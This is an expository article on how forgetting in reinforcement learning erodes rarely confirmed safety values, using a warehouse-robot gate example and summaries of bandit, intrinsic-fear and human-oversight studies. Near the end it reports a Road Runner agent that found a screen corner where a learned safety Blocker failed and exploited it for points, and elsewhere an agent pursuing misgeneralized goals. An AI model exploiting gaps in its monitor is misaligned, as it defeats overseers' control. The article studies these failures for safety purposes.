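# How forgetting stale values also erodes valid ones that are rarely reinforced

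## What forgetting is for and which values it puts at risk

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such programs store a *value estimate* for each action in each situation, which is a prediction of how good or bad that action is. A robot that moves goods around a warehouse might have an estimate of +10 for the shortcut through aisle 7 and +6 for the main corridor, so it mostly takes the shortcut. It learned these values by trying both routes and adjusting its estimates after each reward.

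But if a new rack blocks aisle 7, the +10 becomes a *stale value*, an estimate that was right but is now wrong because the world or the reward changed. A learner in a changing world has to discard stale values, and it usually does so by age or disuse, so old evidence loses influence regardless of which estimate it supports. This is a problem for a *seldom-confirmed value*, an estimate that is still right but rarely receives evidence. Safety constraints are often like this. A rule about what to do while a fire door is closing may matter once in thousands of steps, and the learner gets no evidence for it in between.

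### Why a learner discounts old evidence

The simplest way to estimate a value is to average every reward the action has ever brought. A program can do this one observation at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observed reward − old estimate)

The *step size* is the fraction of the gap between estimate and observation that one update closes. For a plain average, it is 1/n at the nth observation, so an estimate with a long history changes very slowly. Suppose the robot has taken the shortcut 1,000 times at +10 before the rack makes it worth 0. If the robot always picks the route with the higher estimate, it will try the blocked aisle another 667 times before the average drops below the corridor's +6. With a constant step size of 0.1, it will try the aisle only five more times.

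Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove the same point in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Their examples include a radio user looking for a free channel and a website choosing which news stories to show. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always picking the option that is best at that moment. When rewards never change, good policies keep regret growing only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Garivier and Moulines proved that any policy that achieves this must suffer regret of order T/log T or worse once abrupt changes can occur, which is almost as bad as losing a fixed amount every round. No policy can do better than the order of √T in that setting, and the two forgetting policies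 they analysed come within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

Forgetting can help even when the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) describes a simple problem with fixed rules on which a learner that keeps tracking recent evidence beats any learner that settles on a final answer, and it found the same in computer Go. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that neural networks trained on a fixed task learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting. So switching forgetting off whenever the environment looks stable may make learning worse.

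### How learners forget

A *forgetting mechanism* is any rule or side effect that reduces the influence of older evidence on present estimates. A constant step size is one, since each new observation reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a fixed fraction. It acts only when an update arrives, so an estimate in a plain table does not change if it receives no updates.

A *memory discount* instead acts at every time step, multiplying the weight of all past evidence by a factor just below 1. (This is separate from the discount on future rewards, for which reinforcement learning often uses the same symbol, γ.) In the version that Garivier and Moulines analyse, an option's average stays the same while the option goes untried, because the discount shrinks the numerator and denominator equally. But the amount of evidence behind the average shrinks. Their policy adds a bonus for uncertainty, so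 it eventually tries the option again.

A *sliding window* uses only a fixed number of the most recent observations. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) lists as a benefit that the learner need not store anything older than the window. This is also a drawback for a value that is seldom confirmed, because the program cannot restore weight to evidence it has deleted.

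*Value decay* works on the estimates themselves. At each step it moves those that receive no update a little way toward a fixed default, the *baseline*. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, take the idea from models of rodent behaviour, in which the values of the options an animal did not choose drift toward a baseline b at a forgetting rate η:

Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb

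Their own method applies this rule to situations drawn at random from all those the agent could encounter, including ones it never visits. They prove that an estimate that gets no further learning updates ends up at the baseline, which is what they want in their setting. In one test, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill while its engine slowly weakens. A standard value-learning network greatly overestimated the values around the goal. With decay added, the car took more swings as the engine weakened and still reached the top in nearly all the trial runs they plotted. The method earned a higher average return than the unmodified algorithm in all six changing environments, but its lead in the overall ranking was not statistically significant.

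A *restart* is cruder: it erases some or all estimates after a detector reports a change, or at set times.

A replay buffer stores past experience so that the learner can train on it again (*replay*). Sanati and colleagues describe it as a common way to reduce forgetting, while Störck and colleagues list it among the places where outdated information survives. Both are true because the buffer keeps old evidence whether or not that evidence still holds. In Störck and colleagues' tests on a pole-balancing task, an algorithm that trains only on fresh experience did better than their decay method (475.5 against 394.3). A fixed-size buffer that drops its oldest entries first is also a long sliding window.

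Neural networks also forget without an explicit forgetting rule. Training on one piece of knowledge changes shared parameters that another piece depends on, which is called *interference*.

### A robot at a gate

In this example, the warehouse robot's route has a gate with an alarm that is on at one step in 2,000. Entering with the alarm on is worth −100, waiting is worth −1, and the baseline is 0. The designers know the penalty for a short delay, so they fix the estimate for waiting at −1. The estimate for entering starts at its correct value of −100, but forgetting can change it.

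The robot takes whichever action has the higher estimate, so at first it waits. If decay raises the estimate for entering above −1, the robot enters. The *reversal time* is the number of steps without confirmation after which an estimate has faded too far to change the choice it should determine.

The example comes in two versions:

- In version A, an outside signal reveals the cost of entering at every alarm, whatever the robot did. A supervisor's report could do this, or a sensor behind the gate.
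- In version B, the robot learns the cost only by entering.

A robot that has lost this constraint performs as well as one that has kept it except during alarms, which are rare. At each alarm it loses 99 more than it should, or about 0.05 per step over the long run. Sanati and colleagues insist on separating forgetting from performance in general, since a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in how well it does. A loss of this size could easily go unnoticed in average return, the measure on which Störck and colleagues compare their algorithms.

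### Stale or only untested

Suppose that in version B the robot has waited at every alarm for a year. In one warehouse, the danger behind the gate is still there. In another, a technician removed it in March, and entering now carries no penalty. The robot's records are identical in both cases because it never went in. No rule that uses only those records can keep the −100 in the first warehouse and discard it in the second.

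Any learner that sees only the results of its own choices faces this problem. Garivier and Moulines note that in a changing bandit problem, an option's rewards can shift even when the learner isn't trying it. A learner that hasn't tried an option recently therefore can't tell whether its rewards have changed.

The analysis by Störck and colleagues makes the dilemma precise. Write w for (1 − η)^τ, the share of the old estimate that survives τ steps of decay without an update. Then

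error now = w × (present error of the old estimate) + (1 − w) × (present error of the baseline)

If the gate is still dangerous, the old estimate has an error of 0 and the baseline is off by 100, so any decay makes the estimate worse. If the technician has been, these errors are reversed and any decay helps. From a bound based on this formula, they conclude that it is best to forget at once if the old estimate is likely to be further from the truth than the baseline, and otherwise never to forget. Since one usually does not know which case holds, they settle for a rate in between.

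That compromise is reasonable when mistakes in the two directions are about equally bad, but at the gate they aren't. Keeping a stale −100 loses 1 per alarm to a needless wait, while dropping a valid one loses 99. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs something beyond its own record, such as a deliberate test, a signal like the one in version A, or some knowledge of the *hazard rate*, the probability per step that a given value stops being correct.

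### Three kinds of rarity

"Rarely confirmed" can describe quite different predicaments, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest case is a situation that rarely occurs, as in version A of the gate. Each alarm provides complete, unambiguous evidence, so the only question is how much of the estimate remains by the next alarm.

When harm is rare but the situation is common, frequent harmless updates, rather than disuse, erode the learned value. Imagine that the robot can cut a blind corner hundreds of times a day. Each crossing gains 1, but one in 2,000 ends in a collision that loses 10,000, so a crossing is worth −4 on average. A learner with a sliding window of 500 crossings will have no collision in its window about 78% of the time, and it will then rate the short cut at +1. Exempting untouched estimates from decay would not help here, because every crossing updates this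 estimate.

Evidence can also go missing because the learner avoids the danger, no matter how often the situation occurs. If the alarm in version B came on every ten steps, a robot that always waited would still learn nothing new about entering. The more reliably it obeyed the constraint, the less evidence it would collect to support the constraint. Version B as it stands combines avoidance with a rare situation, which is probably typical of serious safety rules.

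### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One risk is that a learned agent will go on valuing a means after it has stopped serving any end. People usually avoid this mistake. For example, the forum post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that they don't usually drive to the supermarket once they know the chocolate is gone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys gained it nothing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation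 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a weaker version of this in a language model moving through a grid. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. That result is only suggestive, because they had prompted the model rather than trained it on the task. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy built a simple example in which a reward function that even slightly mixes means with ends leads to severe misalignment. Forgetting might help, since an agent that kept learning and discounted old rewards might come to value surplus keys less. Langosco and colleagues did not train their agent on the new mazes, so their experiment doesn't test this. But the value of a surplus key and the value of staying out when the alarm is on can both go a long time without fresh reward. A mechanism that forgets by age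 or disuse will therefore erode both, in an order that depends on how often each receives evidence.

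## How long an unconfirmed value lasts under each mechanism

An analyst can find out whether a learner will keep a seldom-confirmed value by first listing every forgetting mechanism in the system. There are often several, and a deep reinforcement-learning agent might combine a step size, a replay buffer that drops old records and a schedule of restarts. For each mechanism, the analyst identifies whether passing time, updates to the same estimate or updates elsewhere in the system trigger the loss, then works out the reversal time and compares it with the gaps between confirmations.

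In version A of the gate example, an alarm comes at about one step in 2,000 and always confirms the danger. The chance that the robot goes more than n steps without an alarm is

(1 − 1/2000)^n ≈ e^(−n/2000)

If a value lasts 2,000 steps, the average gap between alarms, it will expire before the next alarm in 37% of cases. To reduce this to 5%, the value must last about 6,000 steps, and to reduce it to 1%, about 9,200. These figures assume that alarms arrive independently. If alarms come in bunches separated by long quiet spells, the average gap is misleading, and it is safer to use the longest gaps on record.

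### Sliding windows and replay buffers

An observation in a sliding window of w steps keeps its full weight until it drops out, so the reversal time is w. The chance that the window contains no alarm is about 61% for 1,000 steps and 5% for 6,000. If the window is empty, the robot uses the default value that its designers chose for an option without data. If that default is 0, entering looks better than waiting, which is valued at −1, so the robot enters.

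The usual advice on window length doesn't account for this. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a deep reinforcement-learning agent for Atari games that uses a sliding window, repeats the common view that the window should be much shorter than the whole run. For bandit problems, Garivier and Moulines give the formula 2B√(T log T/Υ), where B is the largest possible reward, T is the number of rounds and Υ is the number of abrupt changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, a million rounds and ten changes, it gives a window of about 2,350 steps, which would contain no alarm 31% of the time. The formula balances the harm from stale evidence against the harm from too little evidence, but it has no term for how rarely an important event occurs.

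A replay buffer that drops its oldest records follows the same arithmetic, except that records are pushed out by new ones rather than by the passage of time. Suppose fifty robots each write one record per step into a shared buffer of 100,000 records, and only one robot ever passes the gate. Each record then lasts 2,000 steps, and the buffer holds no alarm about 37% of the time. If that robot were the only one writing, the buffer would almost always hold an alarm. Adding robots in another part of the warehouse can therefore erase what the system has learned about the gate.

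### Memory discounts

With a memory discount γ, an observation has weight γ^n after n steps. The weights of all past observations add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is the learner's effective memory. For γ = 0.999 this is 1,000 steps, and an observation of that age still has 37% of its original weight.

At the gate, this fading leaves the average at −100, but the choice can still reverse if the program blends the average with a default guess, as many statistical estimators do. Suppose the default is 0, with the weight of one observation, and the only evidence is a single past alarm. After n steps the estimate is

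−100 × γ^n / (γ^n + 1)

With γ = 0.999 this rises above −1 after about 4,600 steps.

The choice can also reverse through the uncertainty bonus in the two policies that Garivier and Moulines analyse. Both are versions of UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which gives each option a score and picks the highest. In the sliding-window version the score at round t is

average reward + B√(ξ log(min(t, w)) / N)

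where N is the number of times the policy has picked that option within the window and ξ is a constant that controls how much it explores. Discounted UCB uses a similar bonus, with a discounted count for N. In both, the bonus grows as N shrinks.

Forgetting works well on the changing problems it was designed for. In one simulation, an option that paid out 40% of the time improved to 90% for 2,000 rounds and then fell back, which made a different option the best again. Ordinary UCB took a very long time to return to that option, while the two forgetting policies wasted much less time. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* also reports that both had far lower regret than ordinary UCB on changing problems.

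These policies lose only a coin on each wasted pull of a slot machine, but they do badly at the gate. Suppose the alarm is always on, so the robot chooses only between waiting and entering, and the rewards are shifted to run from 0 to 100 because the analysis assumes that none are negative. With a window of 1,000 steps and ξ = 1/2, the value used in the paper's simulations, sliding-window UCB enters four times in every 1,000 steps. Discounted UCB with the same effective memory enters about once every 85 steps. Both keep entering even though their average reward for entering is exactly right throughout.

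Smaller bonuses would reduce these visits but weaken the guarantee that makes the policies attractive. Garivier and Moulines prove that any policy that does not play every option often enough will at some point miss a change for a long time. Their bonus also grows with B, the range of possible rewards. A worse catastrophe widens that range, so a designer who follows the formula gives every option a larger bonus, and the policy explores more.

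### Value decay

Störck and colleagues trace the value-decay rule, sometimes called Q-learning with forgetting, to research on rats by Ito and Doya (2009), in *Validation of Decision-Making Models and Analysis of Decision Variables*. With forgetting rate η and baseline b, an estimate that started at Q₀ has become, after n applications without an update,

b + (1 − η)^n × (Q₀ − b)

The choice reverses when this reaches the value of the alternative, c. Solving for n gives the reversal time:

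n = ln[(Q₀ − b)/(c − b)] / −ln(1 − η) ≈ ln[(Q₀ − b)/(c − b)] / η

At the gate, Q₀ is −100, c is −1 and b is 0, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 100. With a decay rate of 0.001 per step, the reversal time is ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 steps. In version A, about 10% of the gaps between alarms are longer than that, and the robot enters at the end of each one. Halving the decay rate to 0.0005 reduces that share to 1%.

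A more severe penalty protects the value only slightly, because the time it lasts grows with the logarithm of the penalty. If the penalty for entering were 1,000 instead of 100, the value would last only 2,300 steps longer, and the robot would still enter at about 3% of alarms.

The calculation also assumes that each alarm restores the estimate to −100. If an update closes only a tenth of the gap, the estimate never recovers fully before it starts to fade again, and the robot enters at more than a quarter of alarms. So the decay rate and the step size need to be checked together.

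One implementation detail that can change the answer completely is the baseline toward which values decay. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, each trial pays 1 or 0 and the values of unchosen levers decay toward 0. Since 0 is the worst possible result, neglected levers look worse over time. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses a similar rule to model animals that keep repeating a choice. At the gate, every available action is worth less than 0, so the same rule makes the neglected action look better and makes the robot more likely to try it. Störck and colleagues use this effect in some of their tests by setting a high baseline to make an agent explore.

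A baseline of −2 would prevent the reversal at the gate, because the estimate for entering could never rise above −1. But if the robot used −2 everywhere, it would also start to avoid harmless actions it hadn't tried for a while.

How long the value lasts also depends on how often the decay applies. The figure of 4,600 steps is for decay that applies to every estimate at every step. In the original rule, the decay applies only to the actions that the animal passed over in its current situation. A robot with that rule would lose nothing between alarms. It would have to wait at about 4,600 alarms before its choice reversed, even if no signal ever confirmed the danger, and that would take roughly 9 million steps. The method of Störck and colleagues picks situations at random, so each estimate fades more slowly when there are more situations. With one pick per step among 1,000 situations, the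 value would last about 4.6 million steps.

### Restarts

With full restarts, a value lasts until the next restart. If the robot restarts every 10,000 steps, it meets an average of five alarms between restarts. It never has the constraint at the first of these, so it enters at about 20% of alarms. Longer intervals make this less frequent but never eliminate it.

When a change detector triggers the restart, the loss has nothing to do with the gate. A blocked aisle at the other end of the warehouse can set off the detector and erase a penalty that is still correct. (A restart limited to the affected option avoids this.)

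Some methods restart only part of the system. Störck and colleagues compared their decay method with one that periodically resets a neural network's parameters but keeps the replay buffer. The decay method earned a higher average return in all six of their changing environments. Keeping the buffer helps with a rare value, though, because the network can relearn the value if the buffer still holds a record of it. The robot is then at risk only until the network has relearned it.

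### Constant step sizes

A constant step size causes problems in cases like the blind corner, where the situation is common but harm is rare. The gate in version A avoids this because every update there confirms the danger.

Suppose the robot has a shortcut that pays +1 but costs 1,000 once in 200 uses. On average, each use is worth about −4. Assume that the robot keeps using it whatever the estimate, perhaps because a supervisor orders it to. With a step size of 0.1, one accident drags an estimate of about +1 down to −99. Every safe use then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to +1, so after n safe uses the estimate is about

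1 − 100 × 0.9^n

The estimate turns positive after 44 safe uses in a row. The chance of no accident in the last 44 uses is (1 − 1/200)^44, or about 80%, so the estimate is positive about 80% of the time. A reviewer checking it on a random day would probably conclude that the shortcut was worth taking. Making the accident ten times as harmful only raises the number of safe uses needed from 44 to 66.

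With a step size of 0.001, each accident lowers the estimate by only about 1, but the effect of several accidents adds up. The estimate stays near −4, with a standard deviation of

σ√(α/(2 − α)) ≈ 70.5 × 0.022 ≈ 1.6

where α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the reward from a single use. It is positive less than 0.1% of the time. The difference is that 1/α, the effective memory in uses, is now 1,000, which is long enough to include about five accidents. With a step size of 0.1 it is only ten.

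The drawback is that the robot adapts slowly. If someone makes the shortcut safe while the estimate is at −4, the robot has to use it about 1,600 times before the estimate turns positive, compared with 16 times with the larger step size.

A memory discount has the same effect on an option that the robot uses at every step, because a discount of 0.9 then works like a step size of 0.1. The bonus in sliding-window UCB doesn't solve the problem either. If the alternative to the shortcut is worth 0, the two options differ by only 4 points on average, while the rewards span about 1,000. For a window of 1,000 steps, the proof by Garivier and Moulines rules out further mistakes only after more than 800,000 uses of the shortcut inside the window, which is impossible.

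### Rare events in human choice

People who learn from experience make a similar mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a set of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half pressed buttons to sample each gamble's outcomes as many times as they liked before making one choice for real money. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

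Forgetting may explain this, since recent samples are unlikely to include a rare event. There was some evidence for that, as the average payoffs in the second half of each student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the first half. Hertwig and colleagues point out that such a recency effect would lead people to underweight rare events even after many samples.

But most of the students had drawn small samples. The median was 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig analyzed more than 70,000 choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between learning from description and learning from experience. The evidence on recency was mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found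 it, nine did not, and two found that early samples counted for more. Small samples can't be the full explanation, because a gap of about 15 percentage points remained in studies that reduced or removed the sampling error.

In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) tested a constant step size as a model of human choice. They reanalysed data from 246 people who made 100 choices in each of two or three tasks, some of which carried a 3% or 6% risk of losing 20 points. After every choice, participants also saw what the other options would have paid, much as the robot does in version A. One model updated its estimates with a constant step size. The other stored every trial but based each choice on a few drawn at random. The random-sampling model gave better predictions for 64% of participants. The step-size model also greatly overstated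 the effect of the latest payoff. An option was typically 16 percentage points more popular just after it had given the best payoff, but the step-size model predicted a 41-point increase. Erev and colleagues caution that a better prediction doesn't show that people really choose this way.

Other experiments are hard to explain by steady fading. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that people are willing to take the same risk again right after a rare success, but much less willing one trial later. Their willingness then rises for about 15 trials before it falls again. A constant step size would produce a smooth decline. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* suggests that people may be looking for patterns and relying on the past experiences that best fit the present one.

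Recency therefore explains human behaviour only partly at most, and the comparison doesn't show that people forget as a constant-step-size learner does. It does point to a risk that the retention formulas leave out. Even if the memory is complete, a random sample of ten past trials has about a 74% chance of containing no example of a loss that occurs in 3% of trials. A program that keeps every record but consults only a few before each decision could overlook rare losses in the same way.

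### Comparing the mechanisms

In the table, p is the chance per step that the value is confirmed, and n is the number of triggering events since the last confirmation. The table also includes interference, which has no general formula because the damage depends on what else the network is learning.

| Mechanism | What triggers the loss | How much survives | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
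| Sliding window of w steps | Passing time | Full weight for w steps, then none; chance of an empty window (1 − p)^w | Values for rare situations; rare harms in common situations |
| Memory discount γ | Passing time | Weight γ^n; effective memory 1/(1 − γ) | Rare harms in common situations; with a UCB bonus, also dangers that the learner has been avoiding |
| Value decay at rate η, applied to all estimates | Passing time | (1 − η)^n of the distance from the baseline; reversal time ln[(Q₀ − b)/(c − b)]/η | Values for rare situations; avoided dangers |
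| Value decay, applied only to unchosen actions | Choosing another action in the same situation | The same formula, with n counting those choices | Avoided dangers |
| Constant step size α | Updates to the same estimate | An old observation keeps (1 − α)^n of its initial weight | Rare harms in common situations |
| Full restart every M steps | The schedule | Everything until the restart, then nothing; share of confirmations that come too late [1 − (1 − p)^M]/(pM) | Every learned value, and those for rare situations longest |
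| Full restart after a detected change | A change anywhere, or a false alarm | Everything until the restart, then nothing | Every learned value, and those for rare situations longest |
| Replay buffer of C records that drops the oldest | New records from any source | Each record lasts until C newer ones arrive; chance of no relevant record (1 − q)^C, where q is the share of relevant records | Values for rare situations; rare harms in common situations |
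| Interference | Training on other knowledge through shared parameters | No general formula; requires measurement | Any value that training does not refresh |

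## How avoiding a danger removes the evidence for it

In version B of the gate example, the robot can learn the penalty for entering only by entering, so its estimate of the penalty keeps fading for as long as it waits. Once the estimate has faded far enough, the robot enters again, receives the penalty and relearns its size. It then goes back to waiting, and the estimate starts to fade again.

### The loop at the gate

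With a decay rate of 0.001 per step and a baseline of 0, the reversal-time formula gives about 4,600 steps before entering looks better than waiting. The alarm is probably off then, and the next one comes 2,000 steps later on average. When it does, the robot enters, and the −100 it receives resets the estimate. The robot therefore makes one harmful entry about every 6,600 steps, or roughly 150 in a million steps, and the rate never falls.

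In version B, the robot meets an average of 3.3 alarms per cycle and enters at one of them, or 30%, compared with 10% in version A. Slower decay also helps much less in version B, where halving the decay rate lowers the share only to 18%, compared with 1% in version A. To reach 1% in version B, decay would have to be more than forty times slower than the original, and a stale penalty would then last nearly 200,000 steps.

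A harsher penalty increases the total harm. If the penalty for entering were 1,000 instead of 100, the estimate would take 6,900 steps to fade and harmful entries would be about a quarter less frequent. But each entry would be ten times as harmful, so the average loss would rise from 0.015 to 0.11 per step. With the original penalty, repeated entries don't make the estimate last longer, because each one only resets it to −100. With a step size of 0.1, a single entry lowers the estimate only to about −10, and the robot enters about every 4,300 steps.

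### Why a table keeps the penalty and a network can lose it

The loop at the gate depends on the decay rule. Without decay, a robot that stored its estimates in a plain table would keep the −100 permanently, because updating one cell leaves the others unchanged.

A neural network computes all its estimates from the same parameters. After each observation, the usual training rule moves the parameters by

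step size × error × gradient

where the gradient lists how much the estimate would change if each parameter rose slightly. Because the parameters are shared, training on one situation x also moves the estimate for another situation x′. For small updates,

change at x′ ≈ step size × error at x × overlap of the two gradients

The overlap is always 0 in a table, but it is probably large in a network, because going through the gate with the alarm off may look almost identical to going through with it on. Each time going through with the alarm off turns out better than the network predicted, the update also raises the estimate for entering during an alarm. The robot isn't entering during alarms, so the training data contain nothing to lower that estimate again.

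This is the interference described earlier, which is also a concern for the safety training of language models. It doesn't always weaken a penalty, because the same overlap deepens the penalty if quiet passages turn out worse than predicted.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) is the best-known demonstration of the loop in neural networks. The paper uses deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and usually train on random samples from a replay buffer.

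The simplest task, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and receives a reward equal to its position. Going past either end means falling off, which ends the episode. A simple policy works well, moving right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN soon learned to avoid the fall, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and kept falling off periodically for as long as training continued. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that has lost its record of the falls would tend to favour moving right. The DQN also kept failing at Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and its failure rate settled at a constant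 level.

A large negative reward for falling does not fix this. Lipton and colleagues explain that once new records have pushed the fatal episodes out of the replay buffer, the network stops discouraging the moves that led to them. Keeping every record only postpones the problem, because situations the agent now avoids make up an ever smaller share of the training data. If a buffer holds 50 fatal records among 10 million and the network trains on 32 random records per update, a fatal record will turn up about once in 6,250 updates.

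Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a separate network to estimate the probability that a situation will lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves, the *fear radius*. When a catastrophe occurs, the program saves the situations just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones from that episode in a safe buffer. It never discards the danger records, which is affordable because catastrophes are infrequent. Half of every training batch for the fear network comes from each buffer, so danger remains half of what this network sees however rarely the agent meets it. The DQN then trains toward

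reward + value of the best next action − λ × estimated danger of the next situation

where λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. For Adventure Seeker, they used a radius of 5 moves and a factor of 40, which the program phased in over the first 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

On Cart-Pole, some runs with a short radius survived for millions of steps, but others failed. In the failed runs, the fear network signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. A radius of 20 gave an earlier warning. The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of replaying catastrophic records more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They suspect that the agent needs a wider danger zone, so that the penalty begins before the fatal move. They report the replay comparison only briefly, and it doesn't rule out that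 another replay scheme would work.

Adding a penalty changes the agent's objective, so it could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, a policy that is optimal under an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward, where λ is the penalty factor. (They also prove that the further loss from an inaccurate fear model shrinks as the model gets more training examples.) With λ = 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. But with λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit exceeds the largest possible reward once ε passes 2.5%, and so guarantees nothing. This is a serious restriction in Adventure Seeker because the highest rewards are right beside the edge of the hill.

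The guarantee also assumes that the danger is still there. If someone built a fence along the edge, the best policy would be to stand next to it all the time, and ε would be close to 1. New safe visits would correct the fear only partly. With half of each batch coming from the danger buffer, a well-trained fear network's output for a position approaches

d / (d + h)

where d is that position's share of the danger buffer and h is its share of the safe buffer. Even if the fenced edge came to make up as large a share of the safe records as of the danger records, the estimated danger would remain at 0.5. With a factor of 40, that is a penalty of 20 on a position worth at most 1 per turn. The method keeps valid fears by making stale ones very hard to remove.

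Results on three Atari games were more mixed. The researchers counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than ordinary DQNs. In Seaquest, they scored higher but lost lives at a similar rate, perhaps because the points were worth the penalty. The largest gain was in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road and the ordinary DQN never scored during training. This shows that the extra penalty can guide early learning, but it is little evidence about forgetting, since the DQN had no good policy to lose.

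### Attempted catastrophes in Pong

Lipton and colleagues attribute the repeated deaths to forgetting, but a learning agent might also repeat a mistake because it chooses some actions at random. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations in *Trial without Error*, using the game of Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.

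In the main method, a person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic move. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over permanently. It replaced each catastrophic move the agent attempted with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. For comparison, another agent continued without a Blocker after the human phase, with only a penalty to deter it, set larger than the best total score it could earn. Its rate of catastrophes fell to a low level and appeared to stay there, but it never stopped causing them.

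They then counted how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe, with its learning switched on or off. They also compared an agent that drew its actions at random from its learned probabilities with one that always took the most probable action. The figures are attempts per episode.

| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
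| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued. The rate of catastrophes fell only when the researchers set the learning rate (the step size for updates to the network's parameters) to zero. After the agent had mastered the game, the network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action still moved between about one in a billion and 0.3.

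Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting was the problem, and the table supports them, since continued training caused most of the attempts. But it doesn't show that interference was the only cause. Their agent's training included a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which tends to raise the probability of actions it has stopped taking. Setting the learning rate to zero removes this effect along with any interference. It would also preserve every stale value, so it helps diagnose the problem but wouldn't solve it in a changing environment.

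The Blocker let the agent attempt the forbidden move, receive the penalty and relearn the constraint without entering the zone, so each return was harmless even though the loop continued. This worked for every agent the researchers tried in Pong, including one they had already trained to seek out the catastrophe. Road Runner was harder. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found a corner of the screen where the network failed to recognise danger. Dying there let the agent replay an easy level for more points. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training labels, the death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

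Avoidance also made it harder for the human overseer to collect evidence. Training the Pong Blocker took 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. A new agent attempted one every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation the overseer needed about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid the zone, attempts dropped to about one every 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

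### Fear from supplied examples

Both of these methods need examples of the agent making, or at least attempting, dangerous moves. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, 2025) instead supplied the examples in advance, an approach modeled on how young animals learn from their parents what to fear. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that approached a fatal spot and 38 that did not. The agent received a penalty when its recent movements resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. The fatal spot itself gave no negative reward and only ended the episode.

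Episodes in the simulated sidewalk environment could last up to 150 steps. An ordinary agent survived for 115 on average, and agents with a low or middle threshold for the fear signal survived for 129 and 135. With a high threshold, the signal responded only to very close matches, and survival fell to 108 steps. All of these agents did poorly at the task, with average rewards of about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that had access to an optimal policy. The ordinary agent never reached the goal. An agent with an older design that judged danger from single images survived for only 61 steps. That design produced a constant small penalty, so the agent did better by ending the episode early.

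An agent may not need a first harmful visit to learn a value that is seldom confirmed. Sanchez and colleagues did not test forgetting, however. Their fear network kept what it had learned from a fixed set of examples, and the experiment included no long quiet period and no danger that went away.

### When the danger was never real

A learner who avoids a feared danger gets no further evidence about it, whether the fear is correct or mistaken. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They suggest that people and organisations often seem averse to risk or resistant to change because learners repeat what has worked and so stop gathering information about the alternatives. Observers usually attribute such behaviour to character or culture.

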